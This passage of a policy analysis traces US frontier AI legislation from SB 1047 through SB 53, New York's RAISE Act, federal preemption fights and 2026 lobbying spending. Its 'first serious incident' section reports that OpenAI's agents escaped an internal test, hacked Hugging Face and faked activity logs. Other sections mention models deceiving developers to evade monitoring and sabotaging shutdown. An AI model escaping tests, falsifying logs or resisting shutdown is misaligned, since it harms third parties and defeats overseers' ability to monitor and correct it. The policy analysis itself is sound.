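The original bill was stricter. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to drop a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, reduce penalties where nobody had been harmed, remove references to perjury, and delete a rule on uniform prices for computing power. Wiener made changes on all four points three weeks later, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for one of the sponsors. Calvin attributed the changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

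Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the whistleblower rules for contractors, and it replaced voluntary guidance for auditors with binding state rules. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

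Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, had written to Wiener on 2 August. It complained that executives would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model, however cheaply. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The firm also claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely passed the $100 million threshold. It cited start-ups that had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model.

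Some opponents exaggerated the bill's dangers. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replied that a perjury conviction requires a person to state something they know is false. (Brookings had itself hosted fellows paid by Open Philanthropy.)

The amendments did not win over the largest opponents. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that a developer cannot control what other people do with a model it has published, so the bill would discourage open releases.

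### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 the news site Pirate Wires accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models, and his organisation's political arm was sponsoring a bill that would make developers pay for audits. Pirate Wires was not neutral, because its founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

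Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, whatever Solana's motives were. Even if Gray Swan never carried out an audit, developers preparing for one might have bought its tools. Hendrycks responded within days by announcing that he would give up his shares and continue as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments. Giving up the shares removed his financial interest, but he had held it while his group was promoting the bill. Nobody has shown that the hope of profit explains the audit clause, which many people without shares in a testing company also wanted.

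### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed SB 1047 by about three to one. Eight of California's members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto it, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, so a law that covered only expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

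The first objection is reasonable, but it is an argument for covering more models. The second objection makes more sense for a hiring program than for a general-purpose model, because the same model that summarises emails might also help somebody design a weapon. Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Whatever his reasons, his veto blocked the whole of a strict bill that the advocates had got through the legislature.

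### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then asked three experts to lead a group on frontier AI policy: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 could object that Li had publicly opposed the bill and had founded a start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz, while opponents could object that Carnegie had hosted fellows paid by Open Philanthropy.

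The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents. It also supported whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of models. It cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, since a small developer can build a powerful model. On 9 July Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report's approach, which his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* calls "trust, but verify". The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

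SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above it must publish a short report with each new model. A "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer decides what safety measures the framework contains. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same figures in its federal draft.

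Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the fine applies to.

Several of SB 1047's strongest provisions never appeared in SB 53, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the duty to be able to shut a model down. Legislators made further changes to SB 53 in the last weeks, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed to "opposition concerns". They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also took away the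 attorney general's power to update who was covered and made companies' assessments of internal-only models confidential.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also became narrower. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues. They exclude contractors, so an outside tester who reports a dangerous flaw has no protection under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

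SB 53 ended up close to what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047 a year earlier, with one important exception.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator for frontier models | Division abolished, but an oversight board kept | No new regulator |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Plans had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Companies decide |
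| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, with a faster rule for imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Rules kept | No rules for contractors |
| No checks on cloud customers | Checks kept | No checks |
| A poor safety plan counts against a company after a catastrophe | Included | Left out |

The match does not prove that Anthropic wrote SB 53, because trade groups wanted many of the same things. The law also lacks the "harder incentives", such as stronger liability, that Anthropic wanted in its August 2024 letter. Anthropic had warned there that transparency alone would let companies announce very weak safety plans and face little more than public disapproval. It endorsed SB 53 even though the law can punish a company for breaking its own promises but not for promising too little.

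SB 53 partly meets OpenAI's request about federal and European rules, because the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard that is at least as strict. The bill's official list of opponents includes trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, but no AI developer.

The trade groups objected, among other things, that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from small companies. Andreessen Horowitz had complained a year earlier that SB 1047 would burden small companies. Both concerns are legitimate, but a legislator could not address one without worsening the other.

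The list of supporters is much longer and includes unions, parents' groups and the University of California as well as AI safety organisations. Encode appears three times, under slightly different names.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, made this public on 10 October. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's conversion from a nonprofit structure. It wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about SB 53, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees.

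OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case and that it was fair to ask who was behind the group. Encode said Musk had not funded it. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog that supported SB 53. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

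Kwon's explanation is adequate for the questions about money, since a company sued by a rival may reasonably ask whether that rival is paying the groups that join in. It is much less convincing for the messages about SB 53, a California transparency law, because the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. Fortune described Encode as a three-person nonprofit, so even answering the demand would have been a burden. There is no sign that the subpoenas changed the bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September.

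### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Its main author in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Democrat who later ran for Congress. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

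Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second one to amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's law. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian text. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

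Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, replaced the training-cost threshold with $500 million in revenue, and cut the fines by 90%. But Bores saved some useful provisions. Developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules. California has no equivalent office. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

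| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As passed: training costs above $100 million. As amended: much like SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no unreasonably risky release | Published framework and risk summaries | As passed: safety plan, no unreasonably risky release. As amended: published framework |
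| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | As passed: $10 million, then $30 million. As amended: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main supporters | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action, Hinton, Bengio, Musk | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic, unions | Encode, Hinton, Bengio; OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of signing |
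| Main opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Technology trade groups | Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade groups |

### The first serious incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned what had happened from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

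Late bargaining over SB 53 probably contributed to this gap. The September amendments narrowed several kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm, and under the signed law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. But Snow's reading is disputable, because another clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a cybersecurity test, which is a different kind of test.

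Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the attack met this condition. SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits by then, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness.

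The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### Whose interest the final texts serve

Advocates clearly tried to shape the law in both states, and in California their organisations sponsored the bills. They also changed what the states did, since no state had a frontier safety law before they began. They won published safety plans, a legal duty to follow them, and some incident reporting. They also sought mandatory audits, larger financial penalties and a power to stop dangerous releases, but the final laws left these out or, in the case of penalties, cut most of them.

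The large AI companies gained from nearly all of these losses, and the similarity between the two states' laws made it easier to comply with both. The laws give the public more information than it would otherwise have, but the public still depends heavily on companies to judge their own models.

The advice of Newsom's expert group is a rare independent statement of the public interest with which to compare SB 53. The law follows that advice on disclosure but departs from it by adding a revenue threshold, which mostly helps smaller developers, and by dropping audits, which helps large ones. The Assembly's privacy committee noted that the audit clause had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. If anyone captured SB 53, the evidence suggests that it was industry, and that the capture was the corrosive kind, which weakens a rule. It would be weak capture by Carpenter and Moss's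 standard, because the public is probably better off with the law than without it. Compromise is also a normal part of passing a bill, and legislators could reasonably have decided that audits were premature in 2025.

On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. The bill would station independent auditors in the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thought it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". SB 27, introduced the same day, goes much further than SB 1047 did. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research and could let the state limit how fast their models improve.

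## Congress, preemption and the federal bills of 2026

SB 53 and the RAISE Act will matter little if Congress overrides them, as much of the technology industry has wanted since 2025. AI safety advocates have therefore tried to get a federal law on frontier models passed and to block any federal law that would override the state ones. They have not achieved the first aim. In the fight over preemption, they have so far been on the winning side, alongside much larger allies.

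### The Senate forums of 2023

Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. The guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, as well as Deborah Raji and the head of the largest union federation. Only the eighth forum dealt mainly with catastrophe. Its guests included Yoshua Bengio, MIRI's head Malo Bourgon and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz.

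In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license the most powerful models. OpenAI was publicly asking for licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. So the advocates had fellows in the offices of the senators running the inquiry, an invitation to make their case in person, and the best-known AI company publicly supporting one of their ideas. A donor-funded network able to dictate a law to Congress should have succeeded under these conditions. But in May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI and left the writing of any rules to the committees. Congress passed no statute on licensing or any other aspect of frontier models.

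### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the "Byrd rule" each provision must mainly concern federal money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, tried to get round the rule in June by requiring states to comply with the ban if they wanted broadband funding.

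The proposed moratorium came at a very bad time for safety advocates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a transparency bill in Michigan as the three most significant frontier AI bills at the time. None was yet law, and the moratorium would have made all three nearly pointless.

Most opponents of the ban on state AI laws had reasons other than concern about advanced AI. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected to losing their powers, as did 17 Republican governors. Common Sense Media and other child safety groups feared the ban would override laws on chatbots and fabricated sexual images. Conservative populists such as Hawley and Steve Bannon saw it as a favour to companies they already distrusted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the House bill and later said she had not known it contained the ban. Encode,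 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups worried about advanced AI also lobbied against the ban, and Dario Amodei criticised it in the New York Times.

The last three days suggest that the objections of child safety groups, populists and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, counted most. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for both. The deal would not have protected frontier safety laws. Child safety groups and populists attacked the exceptions, which did not cover any law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

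That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban, because it was going to lose anyway. The safety groups certainly acted, but their share of the victory was probably small. The senators who changed the outcome were Republicans who talked about children, musicians and states' rights, and the ban might well have failed even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The advocates were also lucky, because better-drafted exceptions could have satisfied Blackburn and the child safety groups while leaving SB 53 unprotected.

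### From an executive order to the June draft

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, but negotiators left preemption out of their compromise text. Trump then signed his order of 11 December 2025. A president alone cannot override state law, so the order worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws, and again put some broadband money at risk. It also asked Trump's advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt state AI rules but spare those on child safety. One article in Tech Policy Press predicted in its headline that the order would be "DOA in Court".

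Eight days later Blackburn presented her own plan, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rejects "AI amnesty" but calls for a single national rulebook. The draft text of March 2026 ran to nearly 300 pages and would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. ethanelasky, the safety researcher who wrote about the November conference in Washington, calls it an "anti-AI safety bill" because it preempts state laws, but the duty of care makes that label too simple. The administration's own framework restricted the states less than the moratorium had. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, it would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and would rely on existing regulators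 instead of creating one for AI.

The next attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from regulating AI development for three years in exchange for federal safety duties on the largest developers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought the draft's wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers.

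Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected the trade within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Safety groups objected more narrowly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to loss of control but said, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the bill the best federal framework on frontier safety so far but harmful overall because of the preemption.

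Each new federal proposal has taken less from the states:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Unenforceable for ten years |
| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's deal | Five years, with exceptions for children and musicians |
| December 2025 | Trump's order | Lawsuits and threats to funding |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | No state rules on AI development for three years |
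| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Federal rules prevail on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosure |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws survive |

### How the June draft became the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with two more sponsors from each party. The July text sorts developers into three tiers.

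1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
2. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and taken in more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
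3. With $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, it must also hire a licensed evaluator, who judges at least every six months whether the framework is good enough.

The spending test partly closes a gap left by revenue thresholds, which can miss laboratories with rich investors and few customers. The bill also defines incidents more broadly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft omitted models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring. The July text includes them, and it counts losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, though California's officials decided it did not have to report the attack to them.

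If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it by an order that takes effect on delivery. Anthropic's October draft would have required the secretary to go to a judge first. Other clauses favor the companies more. An evaluator must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an optimistic developer could argue that its model passes this test. Officials may raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even though cheaper training could make smaller models dangerous. Licensed evaluators are immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

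*What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, credits seven weeks of "stakeholder feedback" with narrowing the preemption and sharpening the audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had worried about the June draft and now described "substantial engagement and feedback". Encode's Nathan Calvin called the new version "meaningfully better". Charlie Bullock, who had called the earlier draft harmful, called the new one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". ARI was less satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

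A politician's press release is unlikely to include criticism, but several of the people quoted in this one had complained in June, and the text changed afterwards. This passes the action test and is the clearest sign of movement that advocates can show in Congress. Their advice probably made more difference to the auditing clauses than to preemption. Unions and members of her own party had also told Trahan to drop the preemption, and as a Democrat she had more reason to listen to them than to Encode. Fewer people outside the safety groups had detailed opinions about how an evaluator should report a defect.

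The bill then stalled, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the leadership for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

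### Five bills

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's name on it, and two stronger rival bills had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They write for Transformer, whose publisher has received money from Open Philanthropy, and they want a strong law. The table adds two bills with narrower or more drastic aims, and none of the five is law.

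| Bill | Sponsors | Main power | State law | Status, early December 2026 | Advocates' known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) co-led the July version | New Commerce regulator, outside evaluators, power to block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive in the revised version | July version in committee; revised version released | Comments on the June draft |
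| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Models need approval before release | Stronger laws survive | Introduced 3 December | Schiff credits experts, researchers and companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on the pace of progress | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft | Sponsors asked "safety leaders" for comments |
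| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident | No general preemption | In committee | Endorsed by five groups |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, new federal department | No preemption reported | Introduced in September | Same aim as ControlAI's campaign |

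The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the first three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the licensing idea of 2023. Of the five bills, it comes closest to the barrier to entry Stigler described. Whether it protects the leading companies will depend on how many smaller companies must apply and what an application costs them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote of four years spent learning from "experts, companies and researchers" and of having heard about an existential threat for years. He was also glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", which believers in the bootlegger theory would take as a warning.

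The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that speed up AI research. The federal testing center could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Most of these provisions would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

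*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stressed that Utah could set its own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input from experts and safety leaders. Advocates are therefore invited to help shape the text, but that does not prove they wrote it.

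By 2024, Lieu had decided that fear of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate. On 23 July 2026, he and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model and cut off its users, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. A company that ignored a shutdown order could have to pay $20 million a day. It could appeal the order, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend it.

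*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, lists endorsements from ControlAI, ARI, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. It also overstates what the bill would do. Lieu said the bill addressed both the Hugging Face attack and the episode in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. But the bill lets the secretary give an order only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, and the Anthropic models' ability to hack would not count as one. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, so it is arguable whether that exclusion would apply to them.

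Sanders and Casar want to stop superintelligent AI from being built, rather than rely on an off switch. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that their bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and argued that this would make some of today's AI illegal. ControlAI has pursued the same aim in London and Washington, but it has also endorsed Lieu's far milder bill as "a great step in the right direction", so its lobbyists are evidently willing to accept less than a ban. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

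Wimbish and Dayen also criticized the bills, arguing that "mass panic" was the worst possible setting for making policy and asking why Congress did not simply use existing laws. Something other than lobbying had clearly changed by then, because the same advocates had been asking for much the same things since 2023 with very little success. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and Lieu, Jacobs and Beyer all cited the year's incidents.

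### Who may check the companies

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both depend on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI companies under a federal scheme, so there is reason to contest how "independent" is defined. Of the three drafting conditions ethanelasky heard about, two might exclude nonprofits and anyone funded by donors with ties to the labs. The third would make evaluators wait a set period before hiring anyone who had left a frontier lab, even a person who owned no shares in it. Together, ethanelasky thought, the conditions could keep out METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, four of the better-known organisations that test or study advanced models. Supporters of the conditions reportedly argued that a start-up funded by Y Combinator would be a better evaluator than METR.

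Nobody has published a draft with these conditions, and the account is second-hand. The July FRONTIER text neither bans nonprofits nor names donors, but it requires an applicant to have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", to report its funding sources and to audit its own staff for conflicts. A new under secretary would interpret these requirements. Under this wording, an official who accepted the capture charge could refuse a group funded by Coefficient Giving on the ground that Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

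The argument for such a refusal is respectable. An evaluator whose main donor gains when Anthropic does has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, and courts and auditors treat weaker links as conflicts. But under the bill the developer hires its own evaluator, and a commercial firm that depends on fees from three or four labs has a stronger reason to please them than METR has to please a foundation. A rule that excluded the nonprofit and admitted the firm would be hard to defend as a protection against capture. ethanelasky adds that a lab could choose a mediocre licensed evaluator and deflect blame by pointing to the licence when something went wrong. The cooling-off period is harder to judge. It would slow the movement of staff between labs and their inspectors, but it would also exclude, for a while, many of the people who know how the labs work.

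### The White House accord

While Congress argued, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The White House set deadlines for the accord on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

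Safety advocates failed to win compulsory outside audits, one of their top priorities, in California. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which would have required them, but within about two years the companies agreed, at the president's request, to hire auditors. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The auditors must also start a month before the standards are due. The accord may help the advocates by making audits look normal, or hurt them by giving Congress a reason to wait.

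### What the election changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the four now before it. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship he used to push the moratorium. Republicans will no longer be able to put preemption into a budget bill without Democratic votes. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any of them. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

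Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Beyer, Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides are starting a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee on AI, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

Forecasts of what Congress will do differ. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert whom Newsweek interviewed, told AI leaders to expect some congressional action on safety. ethanelasky thinks a bipartisan bill might pass in the next session. Bullock praised the FRONTIER Act in July but called passing such a law "a pretty heavy lift". Amodei expects the next few months to be an "intense time for AI legislation" and plans to take part. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, replied that he doesn't think Congress "will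 ever bite the hand that feeds it", saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

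## Money in lobbying and in the 2026 elections

Technology companies spend far more than AI safety advocates on federal lobbying, but groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more on candidates in 2026. This spending partly supports both Thomas Massie's complaint about technology executives and the rival claim that rich donors who fear AI outspend everyone else.

### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their lobbying spending every quarter. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, total spending on all subjects rose from $4.41 billion in 2023 to $4.60 billion in 2024 and $5.33 billion in 2025. It is hard to tell how much of that spending concerned AI, because lobbyists report their work under broad headings such as taxes or trade. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists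 in 2025 worked on AI at least some of the time.

The safety groups spend little. The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, reported spending $483,720 over its last 16 months, according to Legis1, which compiles lobbying filings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent about $420,000 in 2025, according to its Longterm Wiki page, though the wiki's automated check could not confirm the number. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, covers the companies' lobbying spending in the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's figure for the third quarter.

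| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023 to March 2025 | $483,720 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | About $420,000, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million |
| Microsoft | January to June 2026 | About $5 million |
| Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million |
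| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |

At its rate for that quarter, Meta would spend in about eight days what the Center for AI Policy reported spending in 16 months. Other safety groups, including Encode and ARI, also lobby in Washington, but Google spent about 30 times as much as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The gap is not new, since Google and Microsoft spent about as much in earlier years. The labs are catching up. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter.

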